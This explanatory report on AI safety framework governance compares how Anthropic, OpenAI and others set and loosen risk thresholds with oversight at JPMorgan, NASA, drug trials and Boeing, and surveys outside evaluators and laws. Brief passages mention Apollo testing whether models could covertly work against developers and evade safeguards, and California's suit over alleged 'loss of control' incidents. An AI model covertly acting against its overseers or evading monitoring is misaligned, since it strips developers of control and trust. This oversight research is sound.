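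In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, which will make agreements between developers and governments harder to reach, but gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Zhu's figures for revisions completed in 2026 vary by developer. Meta and Google DeepMind weakened fewer than half of the existing commitments they materially changed, while Microsoft and xAI weakened about 70%. Some of these revisions may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's.

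### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly. The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. The same two people therefore have a leading role in deciding both where to set a threshold and whether a model has crossed it.

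Anthropic's board must consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing a threshold, but it does not need the Trust's approval. The Trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models would pose the risk anyway. If the Trust refused, Anthropic might be able to amend the policy instead. The Trust's power over board elections makes this harder, but only a right to veto amendments would rule it out.

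Anthropic has strengthened the Trust in other ways. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewer. But the public changelog gives Anthropic's reasons for each amendment and not who approved it, what evidence they saw or whether the Trust objected, a less complete record than ClinGuard's designers asked for when a hospital changes a single cut-off.

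OpenAI and Google DeepMind also approve changes internally. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A safety committee of the board can overrule that decision. Google DeepMind relies on Google's internal governance bodies. None of the three companies requires an outsider's consent.

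All three developers have also made some safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may reduce its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

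Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if rivals did not keep up, while its current policy starts from weaker safeguards and raises them under certain conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying development if necessary. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay development.

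The default matters because developers know little about one another's safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. When it is unsure about a rival, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old one left the stronger ones. The payment gate described earlier works like the old policy, sending any payment that arrives without a score to the clerk.

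OpenAI's condition that it must keep stronger safeguards than its rival should prevent a downward spiral, because a rival with weaker safeguards gains no excuse to loosen them further. But this works only if each company judges the other's safeguards correctly. If two companies underestimate each other's safeguards, both can loosen their own in good faith, then treat the other's loosening as confirmation that they were right. Someone with access to both companies could catch the mistake.

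## How have other fields separated those who run a system from those who set its limits?

Banks, space agencies, drug companies and aircraft makers had to decide who sets the limits on their work long before AI developers did. At JPMorgan Chase, NASA and Boeing, the people running a system had too much influence over its limits, and either the organisation or its regulator changed the arrangement after a disaster. Medical researchers separated the two jobs mostly as a precaution, and their statisticians worked out why the separation matters.

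### A new risk model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2011 and early 2012, its London traders built up a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on the position.

JPMorgan set a $95 million limit on the value at risk (VaR) of its Chief Investment Office. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. Emails later obtained by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations show that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. The request he approved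 mentioned that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the office's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million.

The traders had not reduced their risk. Because the new model's risk estimate was half the old model's, keeping the limit at $95 million had the same effect as raising it to $190 million under the old model. Anyone checking only for changes to the limit would have missed this. Whoever approves changes to a threshold should therefore also approve changes to the program that measures the risk.

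The investment office employee who designed the model had never built a VaR model before. The office proposed the model, and the bank's Model Review Group decided whether to approve it. The group was part of the central risk department, so its members did not work for the office. The bank's own Task Force on the losses found that the office had pressed for a fast decision, and that the group may have overlooked flaws as a result. The group knew that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. It asked the office to automate the process, but approved the model before the office had done so and never made sure that it did. It also accepted very little back-testing, which compares a model's estimates with actual losses.

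The modeller meant one of the spreadsheets to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. A rise from 100 to 110 came out as 4.8% (10/210) instead of 9.5% (10/105). Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every change the spreadsheet calculated and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. A sudden fall in VaR should have prompted a search for such mistakes, but the office had an obvious reason to welcome the lower figure.

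By the end of March the traders had tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. One measure implied a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, close to the eventual loss. One of the office's risk managers thought the figures looked like "garbage". In May the bank went back to the old model, which put the office's average VaR for the first quarter at $129 million instead of $67 million.

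On paper, JPMorgan's Model Review Group met the supervisors' standard. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), already in force at the time, called for validation by staff who neither build nor use a model and have no "stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". It also said that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". The reviewers had no obvious incentive to approve a bad model, but they seem to have lacked the influence to delay one that a powerful department wanted quickly.

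JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, lists changes that would give the bank's risk staff more influence. The board's risk committee would receive regular reports on the approval of important models, the setting of significant limits and responses to breaches. The committee would also have to approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer, and would have a say in that officer's pay. This would make it harder for a chief executive to remove a risk officer who refused a request. The board also cut chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million.

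JPMorgan's account of its own failure raised the same question of independence. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) points out that the bank's Task Force called its views on Dimon "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". A board committee with its own lawyers and expert adviser then examined the Task Force's work and agreed with its substance. Two months later the Senate subcommittee, working from many of the same documents, concluded that the bank had also misinformed investors and regulators.

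In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their rules on validation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for review by objective experts with the independence and standing to bring about changes. However, it gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' position in the organisation. It also allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent and the bank adds controls, such as limits on use. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

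JPMorgan's case offers some support for the new emphasis, because having a separate department did not protect the bank. But reviewers are less likely to be rigorous if the people they review can hurry them, and in January 2012 the investment office could easily have described its need as urgent. The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, describing the technology as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a US bank that used something like the payments agent would have to design its own controls.

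### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven crew members. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had broken the heat protection on the left wing. The shuttle's original specifications allowed no debris to strike the vehicle, but the tank had shed foam on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had pictures. As with the O-rings before the Challenger accident, managers had come to regard the damage as routine. After a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, they gave engineers until after Columbia's planned landing to analyse the problem.

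The managers of NASA's shuttle programme were responsible for its budget and schedule, and they could also waive its technical requirements. The programme had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended moving this power to an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would own the technical requirements and all waivers. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as Warwick reported.

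The board also wanted the authority, not managers, to decide what counted as an anomaly. Managers who call a problem routine do not need a waiver for it, so an authority that controlled only waivers would not have caught the foam problem. In the payments example, the equivalent would be a head of accounts who left the threshold unchanged but reclassified a group of suppliers as trusted.

NASA had already promised stronger safety oversight once, after Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but found one "straining to hold together the vestiges" of an earlier one. The board therefore asked NASA to report to Congress each year on how it was setting up the new authority, so that the effort would not depend on NASA staying committed to it.

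NASA created an Independent Technical Authority in the office of its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior engineers responsible for particular systems. The Return to Flight Task Group, which checked NASA's response to the board's recommendations, concluded that this met the intent of the relevant one. The group said, in findings published by SpaceRef, that the change took technical requirements out of the programme's direct control and provided a check on waivers. Seven of its members were harsher, saying in observations also published by SpaceRef that failures of leadership had made the return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center that could run its own tests, which its safety staff had been unable to do before Challenger.

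A new administrator, Michael Griffin, reorganised the authority in 2006. It now runs from the administrator through the chief engineer, the chief safety officer and the chief medical officer to specialists at NASA's field centres. NASA pays these specialists from outside the programmes' budgets. A programme manager needs their agreement to accept a safety risk, and disputes go up both chains of command until someone settles them. This arrangement is weaker than the board's design, because programmes again manage many of their own requirements and the specialists' main power is to withhold agreement.

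The first serious test came in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer and the chief safety officer both declared themselves "no-go" because foam could still break off some parts of the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The two officials accepted his reasoning about the crew and did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely. The arrangement made their objections formal and public, but Griffin, who made the final decision, was also responsible for the schedule.

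In August 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should come home from the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had lost several thrusters and leaked helium on the way there. Boeing was confident that the capsule was safe, but NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave, so NASA's leaders, including the technical authorities, chose to bring it back empty. It landed without trouble, and the astronauts waited until March 2025 for a different spacecraft. Boeing lost a good deal of prestige, and NASA faced several months of disruption. Before the Challenger accident in 1986 and the Columbia accident in 2003, NASA had resolved uncertainty in favour of flying.

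The shuttle's later record cannot show whether the new authority made it safer. The shuttle lost two of its first 113 flights, or about 1.8%, and none of the 22 flights after Columbia. At the earlier rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

### Looking at a clinical trial before it ends

A clinical trial of a new drug can take years, and someone should check the results along the way in case the drug is killing patients. But a drug company that sees early results will be tempted to stop the trial when they look good. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a few doctors and statisticians who see the results for each group of patients while the company, known as the sponsor, does not.

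The sponsor proposes the rules for stopping the trial, and the committee agrees to them before it sees any results. A separate statistician then prepares the interim reports. After each meeting, the committee tells the sponsor only whether it should continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the formal decision and usually pays the committee's members.

Most trials use a 5% significance test, so a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect if the researchers test the results once. If they instead test after each fifth of the patients and stop as soon as a test succeeds, the drug has five chances to look effective. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

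The tests overlap, however, because each look includes all the earlier data. Let S be the running total of the evidence, to which each fifth of the patients adds a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. After k looks, the test statistic is

Z = S / √k

and the usual test declares an effect if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The correlation between the statistic at look j and at a later look k is √(j/k), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth looks. A misleading result at one look therefore tends to persist at the next, and fewer trials have a false alarm for the first time at each later look. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and his colleagues calculated that the total chance of a false alarm comes to about 14%. With twenty looks, it reaches about 25%.

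Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published the best-known remedy in 1979. Their rule is to stop only if the running total S goes beyond a fixed distance from zero, which is 4.56 for five looks. Dividing that distance by √k gives the value of Z required at look k. The required value is extremely high at the beginning, when there is little data, and close to the usual one at the end.

| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, testing at 5% each time | Z needed under O'Brien–Fleming | Significance level this represents |
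|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

These boundaries bring the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial back to 5%. The trial needs only about 3% more patients to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. An alternative method by Stuart Pocock uses the same threshold at every look, about 1.6%, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the end.

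Both methods fix the number of looks in advance, but committees sometimes need an extra meeting. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed that researchers can instead fix the rate at which they use up the 5%. Under the version resembling O'Brien and Fleming's, a trial may use about 0.6 percentage points of it by the halfway stage, however many times the committee has met. The researchers can then change their schedule, provided that the results they have seen do not influence the change.

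The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in the 1960s, shows the danger of acting on early results. Several times in the first few years, the drug clofibrate appeared to reduce deaths, with results that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The monitoring committee let the trial continue, and by the end the death rate was about 25% in both the clofibrate and placebo groups.

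A committee can also stop a trial for harm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs known to calm irregular heartbeats, and most cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives. In April 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs because 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Committees commonly demand less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and the payments procedure treats tightening and loosening differently for the same reason.

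A trial's monitoring board sees the data itself, so it can contradict the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring board, which the US National Institutes of Health had organised, warned that the company might have relied on outdated information. Two days after the warning became public, AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%. The correction was small, but without the board nobody outside the company could have prompted it so quickly.

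Repeated requests to loosen a threshold make it more likely that a bad change will pass by chance. If the true fraud rate among small payments is 1%, which is too high to allow the change, the auditor's sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no fraud. If the head of accounts is refused and tries again each month with a new sample, the chance that at least one of five samples is clean rises to about 22%. The auditor could reduce this risk by setting a limit of five attempts at the start and requiring 459 clean payments each time, which lowers the chance to 1% per attempt and about 5% overall. A simpler rule is to count any fraud found in an earlier sample against later requests.

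AI developers also test a model repeatedly, at several stages of training and with different sets of questions. If they are allowed to choose afterwards which tests to count, they can reach the conclusion they prefer without falsifying anything.

### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

In the United States, a new aircraft needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design, and the law lets it authorise others to do some of this work. Under a system it introduced in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who judge designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. Boeing's own employees therefore approved much of what the company proposed.

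The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. In the original design, the software could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let a single faulty sensor trigger the movement. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA revised certification documents describing the change.

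Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The U.S. House committee that investigated the aircraft found that Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 how calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed with the plan to avoid that description.

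The same committee found that at least four of these employees knew that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault of this kind in a simulator test, with a result Boeing classed as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. None of the four told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

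An outside body with full authority can still set a threshold too loosely, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered Boeing's MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, relying on pilots to follow an emergency procedure. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for a similar reason, killing 157 people. Boeing employees had failed to pass on what they knew before the first crash, but the FAA itself decided to let the MAX keep flying afterwards.

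Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It left the system of company units in place but changed several of its rules:

- The FAA must approve each person who joins a unit, and must provide expert advisers whom members can contact directly.
- A manager who interferes with a member's work for the FAA breaks the law.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.
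- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can control the aircraft without a command from the pilot.

The Act also created an expert panel to examine the units, and the panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised its unit, which the panel thought had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But retaliation remained possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. The unit's members still worked for Boeing, and the new rules could only limit how Boeing used its power over their pay and jobs.

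A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced the bolts that held it. The failure was in manufacturing, not certification, so we can learn little about the Act from it. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing could not raise the cap, however good its own figures looked. In October 2025 the FAA raised it to 42, relying on its own inspectors' review of the factory. The cap worked much like the ceiling in the payments example.

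Congress has also granted a waiver. Under the Act, new aircraft types approved after December 2022 would need a more modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two versions of the MAX missed that deadline. Boeing argued that giving them a different cockpit from the rest of the MAX family would confuse pilots, and Congress lifted the deadline in exchange for other safety improvements. Boeing's argument may have been right, but setting the limit outside the company had shifted the lobbying to Congress.

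### What AI oversight can borrow

The reviewers in these cases had different combinations of money, power and information.

| Reviewer | Separate budget? | Power over changes | Rules fixed in advance? | Access to raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's Model Review Group in 2012 | Separate from the investment office, not from the bank | Could refuse a model | Few | Depended heavily on the office |
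| NASA's technical authorities | Yes | Must agree to safety risks, but the administrator can overrule them | Yes, with waivers | Yes, including their own tests |
| Clinical trial monitoring committee | Usually no | Recommends only | Yes | Yes, and the sponsor has none |
| Boeing's certification unit before 2020 | No | Approved much of the design for the FAA | Yes, federal regulations | Yes, but the FAA often did not |

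The monitoring committee has the weakest formal position, since it can only recommend and the sponsor usually pays it. But the sponsor can't argue from results it hasn't seen, and everyone agreed on the stopping rule before anyone knew whom it would favour. JPMorgan's reviewers had more formal power, but they had to decide under pressure, without a firm rule on how much back-testing was enough. This suggests that fixing the rules in advance and controlling who sees the data can make up for some lack of formal authority, though four cases from such different fields can't establish how much.

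Researchers may amend a clinical trial's rules while it is running, as long as they have not seen the results. An AI developer could adopt a similar practice without waiting for a new law, by allowing changes to a threshold only before it begins testing the next model. Anthropic would have broken such a rule when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A developer could still make a late change, but it would apply to a later model.

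Blinding is harder to copy from drug trials, because a drug company can leave its trial data with an outside statistician, whereas an AI developer's staff use a new model every day and soon form an opinion of what it can do. An outside reviewer could keep some tests secret and run them independently, but the developer would still have a good idea of how the model would perform.

The comparison is also weak because the AI threshold is harder to measure. A trial committee counts deaths, and its doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. The AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on how fast AI progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly. O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries would not help there, because they control for chance, not for disagreement about what to measure. A developer that commits to a poor measure may later have to either follow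 a bad rule or break its commitment.

AI also changes faster than the other fields. A drug trial may last five years and an aircraft may stay in service for thirty, while Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in about five months. Standing reviewers can act faster than new ones. Trial committees, for example, meet on a schedule and keep up with the data between meetings. But some mistakes can't be reversed, however fast reviewers act. Regulators grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet within days of the second crash, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

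Expertise is the constraint that AI shares most closely with aviation. The FAA delegated work to Boeing's employees because they understood the aircraft and the FAA had too few staff of its own. NASA addressed this by using engineers from the same field centres but paying them separately and relieving them of responsibility for the schedule. A government could do something similar for AI only if enough people with the necessary knowledge were willing to work outside the companies and the companies gave them access to the models.

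## What authority do outside reviewers have over AI thresholds today?

No one outside an AI company can currently stop it from loosening its own safety framework. Outside reviewers now work at Anthropic and OpenAI, three American states have passed laws on safety frameworks, and governments can block the supply of particular models, but developers still write and rewrite their own thresholds. The European Union comes closest to an exception, because its regulator can demand corrections after a developer loosens a framework too far.

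A reviewer can have up to four powers. The power to look lets the reviewer see evidence that the public can't. The power to publish lets the reviewer report on that evidence without the company's permission. The power to recommend requires the company to hear the reviewer's advice and decide what to do about it. The power to refuse means a change takes effect only if the reviewer agrees. The auditor in the payments example can refuse, so the threshold stays at 30 until the auditor signs.

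### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would therefore examine the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

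Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

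Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators at the level below see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, is at the lowest level, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons, a field where Anthropic had just changed a threshold with little explanation. If SecureBio thought the new threshold too loose, Anthropic could refuse to let it publish that opinion. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

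Even at the highest level, a developer can redact much of the evidence behind a review. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a serious concern because faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger. METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

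Redactions were lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, which covers the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Apart from a few cases that METR noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research is testing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is examining the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies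 the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. None of these tasks covers the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

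OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

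Conversations with staff matter because formal documents often leave out their doubts. At NASA, an 18-page warning about the O-rings shrank to a single chart as it moved up the hierarchy.

### What METR's reviews have changed

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR read the 11 February version and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It published its opinion of both and explained how the two reviews differed. METR expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report.

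METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

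METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also had material from its previous review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

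In these cases METR could review material, publish its findings and make recommendations, and Anthropic revised its documents during the reviews. An outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 also led OpenAI to monitor more of its training runs.

The reviewers corrected Anthropic's arguments but did not change its thresholds. A reviewer who asks whether a model has crossed a threshold has to use the developer's wording, and Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in both April and July. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it was so unclear whether the models had crossed the threshold that the wording could have decided the answer. METR's review may have contributed to Anthropic's announcement that month that it had met the threshold, although the company gave other reasons.

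### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

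The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text allows the four steps to be made law later.

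OpenAI has already cited the accord as one reason for its embedded assessments. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord was also a change of direction for the administration, whose former AI adviser, David Sacks, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

Under the accord, the auditor's job is to check that the controls work, but neither the auditor nor the board committee has a say in the thresholds at which those controls apply. If a company raised a threshold, the auditor could truthfully report that the controls were working correctly at the new level.

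A company can choose to give outsiders binding power. Meta did so with its Oversight Board, which it launched in 2019 and whose members urge AI developers, in Tech Policy Press, to learn from their experience. The board's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram bind Meta, but its recommendations about Meta's general rules don't. Because a threshold is a general rule, an AI developer that copied this arrangement would let outsiders overrule it on whether a given model had crossed a threshold, but would remain free to move the threshold.

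### What the laws require

| Law | Starts | Duties of large developers | Can an outsider refuse a loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Pay for an independent audit every year and publish a summary | No |
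| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforcement since August 2026 | For those that sign the Code, send the regulator each new version of the framework | Not beforehand, but the regulator can demand corrections |

California trusts developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, while government bodies have powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so the state enforces whatever threshold the developer has chosen. That gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can drop it and publish a justification, which no official has the power to reject.

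The duty to justify changes hasn't obviously made developers more open either. In Zhu's comparison, which covers only eight framework revisions, the share of undisclosed changes was no lower after the law took effect.

Developers can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic has published a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. If the legal duty covers only the framework, Anthropic could change its Responsible Scaling Policy without being legally required to explain why. So far it has given reasons for most changes anyway.

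States can also sue after something goes wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents that, according to the state's attorney general, showed a "loss of control".

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission audits of their compliance. The audits will show whether developers follow their own frameworks. But a developer that loosened its framework the year before could still pass, because the auditor would check it against the looser version.

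How much the audits reveal will also depend on their depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. It concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries.

The European Commission has stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

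Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and of every update within five business days of adopting it. According to MINT Research, the Code also requires them to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that European law only recommends outside evaluation, which is consistent with the Code's requirement because signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers that don't sign must still meet the EU AI Act's own requirements.

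If a developer loosened its framework so much that it no longer met the Act's requirements, the Commission could order it to make changes. This is the closest any outsider comes to being able to block a loosening. But the order would come after the change, and the Commission would need to show that the developer had broken the Act. It could not reject a new threshold just because the old one was safer. The enforcement powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how strictly the Commission will use them.

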